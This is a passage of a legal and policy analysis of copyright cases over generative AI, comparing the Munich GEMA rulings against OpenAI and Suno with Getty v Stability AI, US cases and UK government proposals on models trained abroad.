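This is a fair criticism of the broader conclusions. A screenshot proves that a model produced a lyric once, and Getty's experiments in the London case proved that Stable Diffusion could draw a watermark, but neither shows how often this happens. But long passages from nine songs are still good evidence that the models had memorised those songs, and GEMA did not need to prove that they had memorised anything else.

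*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, argues that the Munich court stretched the meaning of reproduction too far by treating the mere possibility of reconstructing a work from the parameters as enough to infringe. The post proposes that a model should count as a copy only if people can perceive the work through normal use. This test would avoid liability for a text that only a specialist could recover after thousands of attempts. OpenAI might still have been liable under it, because asking a chatbot for song lyrics is normal use.

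OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The appeal was still under way on 19 August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

### The same chamber on music

GEMA's second case was against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. On 31 July 2026, the Munich court ruled on six musical works, including "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young". Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* notes that nobody disputed that Suno had trained on them, and that relatively simple prompts produced songs that reproduced them.

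Comparing music is harder than comparing lyrics because two songs can share a common chord sequence without one copying the other, and a generated melody can follow an existing one in a different key or arrangement. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the Munich judges carried out their own musicological analysis in their 143-page judgment.

Conventus Law describes GEMA v OpenAI as concerning a tool that turns text into text, and the Suno case as concerning one that turns song lyrics into music. If a user supplies the lyrics of "Forever Young", finding those words in the output doesn't show that the model's weights contain them. But the lyrics don't specify the melody, so if the generated tune closely matches the original and is more than a common pattern, the model probably retained it from training.

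The court found four kinds of infringement: copying the songs for training in the United States, reproducing them in the model in Germany through memorisation, offering that model to the public, and reproducing and communicating the songs through the outputs. It applied US law to the training and rejected Suno's fair use defence. It took the idea of a copy in the weights seriously enough to treat offering the model as a way of communicating the songs inside it.

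The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from the London freelance branch of the National Union of Journalists, reports that the court compared Suno's model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording. Both formats discard some detail and need software to turn the numbers back into something people can see or hear. The comparison is a good answer to the argument that numbers cannot be a copy, and it works for the six songs that the court found in the model. It describes the whole model less well and does not extend to everything in Suno's training data, because an MP3 file exists to preserve one recording, while most of a model's weights help it produce many different songs.

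According to PPC Land's summary, the order requires Suno to stop storing the six works "as parameters or other data structures" inside the model and to stop offering that model in Germany. Removing a song from a trained model is harder than deleting it from a database, because the weights that retain it probably also affect other outputs. Filtering the outputs would stop users from hearing the songs but would leave the copies that the court found in the weights. If the order stands, Suno may therefore have to retrain the model without the songs or withdraw it from Germany.

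The ruling also required Suno to pay damages and disclose the scale of its use. It was not yet final when CMS described it. The same chamber decided both cases and built on its earlier reasoning in the second, so the two judgments are not independent. Together they show a settled view in one first-instance court, and the OpenAI appeal could undermine both.

### The opinion in Like Company v Google

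EU copyright law is largely common to all member states, and the EU Court of Justice is the final authority on its interpretation. The first generative AI case to reach that court is *Like Company v Google*, C-250/25. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the judges, gave a non-binding opinion on how to decide it. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, notes that the Court often follows such opinions, but the judges have only begun to deliberate and have not set a date for judgment.

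Like Company, which runs Hungarian websites, complains that Google used its articles to train the Gemini models and then reproduced them in Gemini's answers. Its example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user asked Gemini for a summary, and the answer gave the dimensions of a planned pool that the article had never mentioned. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Like Company relied only on a separate EU right for press publishers and confirmed at the hearing that it did not claim copyright in the articles.

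Szpunar concentrated on the answers given by Gemini, a chatbot that can retrieve a news article from the web while answering a question and draw on it in the reply. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he sees two ways this could infringe the publisher's reproduction right. The chatbot might have accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, or its answer might reuse the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may repeat the facts in the article. Rijo reports that Szpunar thought the dolphin summary probably did not infringe.

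He also thought that a chatbot generally makes an article available to the public if its answers systematically reuse the article's recognisable wording. The provider is responsible if this reuse is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it.

None of this shows that the weights contain anything, because Google's software fetches the article when the user asks the question, so any copied wording can come from the website. In the GEMA cases, by contrast, the lyrics and melodies had to come from the model.

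Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he did not regard training as an "online use", the only kind of use the press publishers' right covers. He added, for completeness, that the mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works. Cornelißen sets out two limits on this exception: developers must have lawful access to the works, which rules out pirate sites, and copyright owners can opt out in machine-readable form.

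Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, considers that training involves acts of reproduction. His discussion of this includes a separate subsection on "the trained model in itself", but the Court's press release reports no conclusion about the model. Anything he says in that subsection would be weak authority, because he calls the training questions hypothetical and warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional.

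Szpunar's general view of the mining exception could still matter to the German appeal. If the exception covers copies made during training but not a song that remains in the finished model, Szpunar and the Munich court would both be right. If it also covers the song that remains, the Munich court was wrong to refuse to apply it. The directive's time limit on keeping copies supports the Munich court, because keeping the results of an analysis doesn't require keeping a retrievable song lyric. The Court of Justice could settle this, and its ruling would bind the German courts. But if it follows Szpunar's advice and declines to answer the training questions, it will probably leave the issue for another case.

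### Stable Diffusion in a California court

The closest American case to Getty's is *Andersen v Stability AI*, which also concerns Stable Diffusion. In January 2023, the illustrator Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Stability, the image-generator company Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt in a federal court in California. More artists joined later, and the plaintiffs added Runway as a defendant. They objected to the training and also claimed that the model itself was an infringing copy because it contained their pictures in compressed form.

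Judge William Orrick at first found this unclear, and in October 2023 he dismissed most of the claims. He let the artists amend their complaint but told them to explain what they meant by "compressed copies". The amended complaint relied on published research into memorisation and on a remark by Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them.

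That remark cannot be right as a technical description, since it implies compression by a factor of 50,000. But when a defendant asks an American court to dismiss a case at the outset, the court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. On that assumption, Orrick held in August 2024 that the artists had described a plausible claim.

He said that the works might be in the model as "algorithmic or mathematical representations", and that this different form did not defeat the claim at that stage. He also let the claim proceed against DeviantArt, which had used Stable Diffusion in its own image generator but had not trained the model. The copyright claim against DeviantArt therefore depended on the model containing copies, much as a claim against a British importer would.

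The ruling is therefore closer to the Munich court's than to the London court's, because it accepts that a model's numerical weights could be a copy. But it only allows the artists to try to prove their case, and they would still have to show which of their pictures are in the weights.

In November 2023 another judge in the same federal district, Vince Chhabria, had rejected a broader argument in *Kadrey v Meta*. A group of writers claimed that Meta's Llama language models were themselves infringing adaptations of their books, because the models could not work without information extracted from the books. Chhabria called this "nonsensical" and said that nobody could regard the models as a recasting or adaptation of the books.

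Like the writers, Getty argued that a model infringed because protected works had gone into making it, without identifying a particular work that someone could get out. Chhabria was dealing with adaptations and the English judge with imported articles, but both thought that a model's dependence on the works was not enough to make it infringing.

### What the Copyright Office and US scholars think

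In May 2025, the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, released a pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training. The Office thinks that whether a model's weights infringe the reproduction or adaptation right depends on whether the model has retained or memorised substantial protected expression from a work. It reasons that if a model can produce a close copy of a work without the user supplying the expression, that expression must be in the weights in some form. Anyone who copies those weights could then infringe, even if they had no part in training.

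A developer could still raise fair use as a defence, and courts do not have to follow the US Copyright Office. Its view is useful in comparing the London and Munich rulings because it treats memorisation as varying from work to work, so a single model can contain a copy of one photograph but not of another.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* is less confident about current American law. It argues that neither the statute nor earlier cases settle whether weights are a copy. It predicts that courts will find a copy of a particular work only if that work is easy to extract, and it calls this likely result unsatisfying as policy. Mark Lemley, one of its two authors, has represented defendants in the *Andersen* case. The other, A. Feder Cooper, argued in earlier work with James Grimmelmann that a model contains a copy of whatever it memorises.

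If the test for a copy is whether a protected photograph can be extracted from the model, then, oddly, software outside the weights might affect the result. Suppose a developer offers a model through a website that blocks every output resembling a protected photograph. An ordinary user cannot extract the photograph, but someone who downloads the same weights without the filter can. The hosted and downloaded versions might therefore be treated differently under a test based on what users can extract, whereas the filter should make no difference under a test based on what the weights contain.

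### Getty's own American case

Getty sued Stability in Delaware in February 2023. After more than two years of argument over whether the court had jurisdiction, Getty dropped that case in August 2025 and filed a new one in federal court in San Francisco. The new case was three months old when Getty lost in London, so it had produced no findings about the model for the English judge to consider.

Getty can win in the United States without the weights being copies, because its claim there covers the copying of its photographs for training. Stability gave evidence in London that the training computers were in two American data centres, which makes it easier for Getty to show that US law applies. Stability can argue that the copying was fair use, a defence with no direct equivalent in Britain.

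Getty conceded in the English case, for the purposes of a particular argument under the CDPA, that Stable Diffusion stored none of its works. That concession does not determine what Getty can prove in California, where a court would consider the evidence and claims before it.

### Do Munich and London disagree?

The authorities compare as follows.

| Authority | Legal test | What was conceded or proved about memorisation | Result |
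|---|---|---|---|
| High Court, *Getty v Stability AI* (2025) | An infringing copy must contain a copy of the work, or have contained one | Getty conceded that the model stored none of its works. The experts agreed that such models can memorise pictures | Secondary infringement claim dismissed |
| Munich Regional Court, *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) | Memorised lyrics are a reproduction if the model can output them recognisably | The court found that the models had memorised nine lyrics | Infringement, under appeal |
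| Munich Regional Court, *GEMA v Suno* (2026) | The same approach, applied to music | Suno had trained on six songs, and the court found that the model had memorised them | Infringement, not yet final |
| Advocate General, *Like Company v Google* (2026) | For outputs, unlawful access or recognisable reuse of the article's wording | Nothing showed that Google had trained on the articles | Advice only, with judgment to follow |
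| Federal court in California, *Andersen v Stability AI* (2024) | Whether the artists had plausibly alleged that the model contains their works | Nothing proved, because the judge assumed the alleged facts were true | Claim allowed to proceed |
| US Copyright Office (2025) | Whether the weights retain substantial protected expression | No findings about a particular work | Non-binding opinion |

The Freelance overstates the conflict when it says that the Suno judgment "directly contradicted" the ruling in Getty. One way to test the claim is to swap the facts of the two cases.

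The Munich court found copies in OpenAI's and Suno's models because the models could reproduce particular works. In London, Getty had no evidence that Stable Diffusion could reproduce any of its photographs, and it accepted that the model did not store them. With the same evidence and concession, Getty would probably have failed to show a copy in the model in Munich too.

The German and English courts reached different results mainly because the facts differed. If GEMA had sued in London over imported weights that reliably produced the words of "Atemlos" when asked, it could have accepted the High Court's rule that an infringing copy must contain a copy, and argued that these weights did. The judge's decision about Getty's photographs would not have prevented GEMA from winning.

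The two courts also answered different questions. Getty argued that the way Stability made the weights was enough to make the model an infringing copy, whatever the weights contained, while GEMA argued that the weights contained its members' songs. The Munich court never held that a model is a copy of everything used to train it, and its willingness to apply the mining exception to assembling training data suggests that it would not. The German cases that the BPI cites in Getty's appeal therefore support the claim that a model's weights can contain copies of particular works, which Getty chose not to argue.

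There is still some tension in how the courts describe weights. The English judge said that the weights of Stable Diffusion were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (para 600). OpenAI made a similar argument in Munich and lost. If a later English court read her sentence as describing every neural network, it would have to reject GEMA's argument and would then be in real conflict with the Munich court.

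Reading the sentence so widely would be a mistake. The judge had already quoted the experts' evidence on memorisation, and a model that has learned the pattern of one song exactly can reproduce that song. The Munich court recognised this, but the facts of the London case did not require the judge to address it.

An English claimant who could prove memorisation might be better placed than GEMA in one respect, because the British text and data mining exception covers only non-commercial research. A company whose model had memorised photographs could not use the defence that OpenAI tried in Munich. The claimant would still need to prove an infringing act in Britain, such as importing the weights with the necessary knowledge.

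The harder disagreement may be over how easily a user must be able to get a work out of the model. The Munich court relied on simple prompts, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* predicts that American courts will require straightforward extraction, and the Copyright Office asks whether the expression came from the model or from the user. A lyric that appears whenever someone asks for it passes all three tests. A photograph that Stable Diffusion reproduces in ten of 500 attempts, the threshold Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used to identify copies, might pass the Copyright Office's test but fail the other two.

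## Can a developer train abroad and supply the model in Britain?

Under the High Court's ruling, the answer is mostly yes. A developer can copy photographs without permission in Oregon, train a model on them there and supply it to British customers without infringing UK copyright, as long as the weights contain no copy of a protected work and the model's output doesn't reproduce one. New Law Journal's *AI copyright clash* (2025) called the ruling a relief for developers for this reason. The Court of Appeal could change the answer for models that people download, but a win for Getty would not affect models that stay on foreign servers.

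### The claims still open to an owner

The table sets out what a claimant can still claim in Britain. In every case the claimant must also prove that it owns the copyright or holds an exclusive licence.

| Situation | Claim under UK law | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the UK | Primary infringement, for copying the work | Someone copied the work in the UK during training or development |
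| Training abroad, hosted service abroad | Only over outputs that reproduce the work | The output, the prompt, and signs that the output came from the owner's work |
| Training abroad, downloadable weights | The same claim over outputs, plus secondary infringement over the weights if Getty wins its appeal | For the weights: use of the work in training, supply in the UK and the developer's knowledge |
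| Downloadable weights shown to contain a memorised work | Secondary infringement, and probably primary infringement by anyone who copies the weights in the UK | The model can reproduce the work from a prompt that doesn't supply its details. Secondary infringement also requires knowledge |

Training in the UK carries the clearest risk, although no British court has ruled on it. In its March 2026 *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government takes the view that downloading works in Britain to train a model infringes copyright unless the developer has a licence or an exception applies. Some developers rely on the exception for temporary copies, which was meant for uses such as a web browser's cache. It covers only copies that are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technical process and have no economic significance of their own. A developer that trained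 the way Stability did would struggle to meet those conditions, because Stability's training process kept every picture on Amazon's servers for later use.

Many start-ups take a model trained in America or China and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialist collection such as medical images. If a British start-up copies the collection in Britain without permission, the collection's owners can sue, wherever the original model came from. The government thinks these companies are less able than large developers to move their fine-tuning abroad.

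A claim over copying in Britain covers only the works copied there. Suppose a developer trains a model in Oregon, but an engineer in London downloads 5,000 of the training pictures to a laptop to test a filter. Only the owners of those 5,000 pictures could sue over copying in Britain, even if the developer copied millions of others in Oregon.

With a hosted service, the copyright owner's claim in Britain concerns the model's outputs. The government says that if a user asks for a copy of an artist's work and the service produces one, both the user and the provider may be liable. It is less clear who is responsible when an innocent prompt produces a copy, and Getty dropped the claim that might have settled this. A provider can limit such disputes by blocking the prompts involved, as Stability did. Some chatbots also fetch articles from the web as they answer, and if this makes copies on computers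 in the UK, the provider needs a licence or an exception for those copies too.

An owner can also sue over the training in the country where it took place. Under international treaties, most countries protect British works on the same terms as their own, so a British photographer can bring a claim in the United States over copying there. The developer can then argue fair use. By March 2026, according to the government, copyright owners had reportedly brought more than 70 AI cases in American courts, most involving fair use.

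If Getty won, copyright owners would find it much easier to get evidence that downloadable weights infringe, at least where the developer used a public dataset, because they could rely on the training data instead of the contents of the weights.

A copyright owner who can make the model reproduce a work can also address the knowledge requirement simply by sending the developer the prompt, the output and the original. A developer that kept supplying the weights after that would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to believe they contained a copy. But this works only if the weights reach Britain.

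### Proving where training happened and what went into it

Getty's training claim failed for lack of evidence rather than on a point of law, so another copyright owner could bring the same claim against a company that had trained its model in Britain, though it is difficult to find out where the training happened.

UK law does not require developers to publish where they train. In September 2022 an article on the website of Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich said that the model had been trained on Stability's servers (High Court, para 32). This description did not reveal that the servers were a cluster rented from Amazon outside the UK. The researchers used the cluster over the internet, so the addresses of the company and the university were unreliable evidence of where the copying happened.

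The developer and its cloud provider hold the best evidence of where a model was trained, such as server records, invoices and staff messages. A copyright owner normally sees this evidence only through disclosure, after it has started a claim. It may therefore have to sue before it knows whether it has a case, as Getty did, relying on an inference.

Getty knew much more about the training data. Developers publish documents called model cards to describe their models, and the cards for v1.x and v2.x listed LAION-5B as the source. Anyone could search LAION's list for addresses on Getty's websites. The watermarks in the model's pictures were further evidence. But the cards for XL "no longer record how these Models were trained" (para 42). Both sides agreed in court that XL had also used parts of LAION-5B (para 46), but a photographer could not have learned this from the card.

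Most copyright owners are worse placed than Getty. An illustrator whose pictures have no watermark and appear mainly on other people's websites has to look for copies at web addresses they may not know. They can bring a claim worth up to £10,000 in the small claims track of the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court without a lawyer and with very limited risk over costs, but they would still have to find out what a developer copied and where.

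Creative industry bodies therefore want the law to require developers to disclose their training data. This would help most with claims over training in Britain, and with claims over imported weights if Getty wins. It would help less with a model trained and hosted abroad because, under the present law, proving that a photograph was in the training data would not establish an infringement in Britain. The copyright owner could still use the information to negotiate a licence or sue in another country.

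A duty to disclose only the training data would not have given Getty the evidence it lacked either, because Getty needed to show where the model was trained. Earlier disclosure of the location might have saved both sides a great deal of money, but it would probably have ended the claim sooner, since Stability's evidence indicated that the training took place in American data centres.

### Should UK law reach training abroad?

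Getty told the judge that developers would threaten the existence of the creative industries if they exploited creative work without regard to its owners' rights, but it denied that its claim was a threat to AI (para 12). The judge said she could decide only the issues left in the case, and she did not try to settle the policy dispute (para 13).

Creative industry bodies object that developers can avoid British licence fees by training elsewhere and still sell to British customers. In *MPA Welcomes House of Lords Committee Report Supporting Creator Licensing for AI*, the Music Publishers Association calls for "no border loopholes", which would make any service operating in the UK follow UK copyright rules wherever its developer trained the model. The News Media Association, which represents news publishers, asked the government to extend copyright law to every generative model linked to the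 UK. These groups want fair competition and more bargaining power, since a developer has less reason to pay for a licence if it can train abroad without one. The Publishers' Association cited a report that AI developers spend only 0.1% of their budgets on licensing.

In a government consultation that closed in February 2025, before the Getty trial, the Publishers' Association also said that supplying a foreign-trained model in Britain already infringed copyright if the developer had trained it on protected works. The High Court has since rejected that view for models that contain no copies of those works, so the publishers now need a higher court to disagree or the law to change.

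Developers and their supporters reply that wider liability would keep models out of Britain. The IP Federation, which represents companies that rely on intellectual property, urged the government not to introduce it and said the way to create a level playing field was to make Britain a better place to develop AI. The government accepts that some providers might withdraw their models, delay them or remove features. That would hurt British companies, many of them start-ups, that build products on those models. The Startup Coalition, a lobby group for start-ups, argued in a related debate about a training exception that developers would train on British data anyway and that Britain would miss "the economic upside".

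Both arguments depend on predictions. Before the Getty judgment, the large AI companies told the government that they already trained their main models outside the UK, usually in the United States, so the ruling did not cause them to leave. Copyright is only one influence on where they train, along with computing facilities, energy costs and support for new companies. The creative industries have a better argument about payment, because the ruling gives a developer abroad one less reason to buy a licence from a British copyright owner.

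The warning about withdrawal comes from people with an interest in the outcome, and the government calls the effects uncertain. The warning is most convincing for models that developers give away. A company that publishes its weights for free may earn nothing from a British download, so it could block British users at little cost, whereas a company that sells access to a chatbot would lose paying customers.

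If Parliament applied UK copyright rules to all foreign training, the rules would cover foreign works too, because Britain protects them under the same treaties that protect British works abroad. A developer in California might then need licences for American newspapers before it could offer its model in Britain, even if American courts had held that copying them was fair use. Many of the payments could go to owners outside Britain. A rule that protected only British works would avoid this problem, but it would be hard to reconcile with those treaties.

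British copyright owners do sell some licences without such a rule. The government cites research by CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, which found 14 announced AI licensing deals in 2024 in which the content provider had a British parent company. All of them were in news or academic publishing, where a single company may control a large archive. Groups representing individual creators said their members could not license work to AI companies. Getty launched an image generator in 2023, developed with the chipmaker Nvidia and trained on Getty's own licensed collection (para 28). That shows a developer can build a commercial image generator from licensed pictures, though few developers have a picture library like Getty's.

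Parliament could extend the law in two ways. It could make supplying a model in Britain an infringement if training it here would have infringed, and leave copyright owners to sue. Or it could require models to meet UK rules before anyone can market them in Britain, as it does for medicines and cars. Either could cover hosted services, which the present Act does not cover even on Getty's reading. The government thinks a market access rule would probably need a regulator and could be complicated to enforce. The EU's AI Act makes transparency and other rules a condition of market access, but the government thinks it is too early to know how well that works.

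In 2024, more than a year before the judgment, the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Music proposed making compliance with UK copyright law "a condition of market access" for any AI model used in Britain (Complete Music Update, 2024). Its chair, the Labour MP Kevin Brennan, wanted a UK AI Bill that was "pro-copyright and pro-creative industries". The APPG is an informal group of MPs and peers, and Music Business Worldwide's *UK lawmakers call for AI legislation to protect artists from deepfakes* notes that the industry body UK Music funded its report. The proposal is good evidence of what the music industry and sympathetic politicians wanted, but it was never Parliament's position.

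### What government and Parliament have done

In December 2024 the government began a consultation on copyright and AI. It preferred a new exception that would let developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless the owner had opted out. While the consultation was open, copyright became one of the main disputes over the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Parliamentarians proposed amendments to extend UK copyright law and transparency rules to models trained overseas, but the amendments did not become law.

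The Act instead required the government to assess the economic impact of the options in the consultation (section 135) and to report on the use of copyright works to develop AI, including systems developed outside the UK (section 136). Wilkins (2026) explains in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* that the government had nine months from 19 June 2025 to do so. Section 137 also required a progress statement, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology provided in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025.

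The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *AI, copyright and the creative industries* on 6 March 2026. It wanted the government to rule out a commercial training exception with an opt-out, build its policy around licensing and require developers to disclose their training data in detail. PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* quotes the committee's warning about "long-term dependence on opaque models trained overseas". Asokan, in *House of Lords Committee endorses licensing-first approach to AI and copyright*, thinks the report's most important contribution may be its frankness about enforcement, because a licensing policy may not cover models trained in more permissive countries whose weights contain no copies.

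The government published both reports on 18 March 2026 and said it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out. Only 3% of respondents had supported that option, while 81% wanted stronger copyright with licences required in all cases. These figures are a poor measure of general opinion, because many of the 11,520 responses followed templates circulated by campaigns. But some AI developers also disliked the option, because they expected so many copyright owners to opt out that it would be of little use. The government plans to gather more evidence and consider other approaches, and has not ruled out every exception.

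The government decided not to change copyright law "at this time" for models developed abroad. It wants the courts to consider the question properly first, and will review its position as cases and markets develop. Stability has told the Court of Appeal that any extension of liability is a matter for Parliament. If the court agrees, copyright owners will have to ask the government for legislation.

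The UK government chose to develop best practice on transparency with industry and experts, and decided not to create a regulator for now. Its economic assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only illustrates the likely costs and benefits and identifies where more evidence is needed.

The government has since said that it is considering a legal duty of disclosure, among other options. It said this on 27 August 2026 in response to Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which had passed the 10,000 signatures needed for a reply. Any duty would have to be workable and give copyright owners useful information. The government also said it would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes would support the creative industries, the AI sector and the wider economy.

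By the autumn it was unclear who was in charge of the policy. On 13 October, after a reorganisation of government departments, Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She asked him to say by 30 October which minister and department were now responsible for AI and copyright, and when the government would publish its review of how creators can control the use of their work, including the best practice on transparency it had promised in March.
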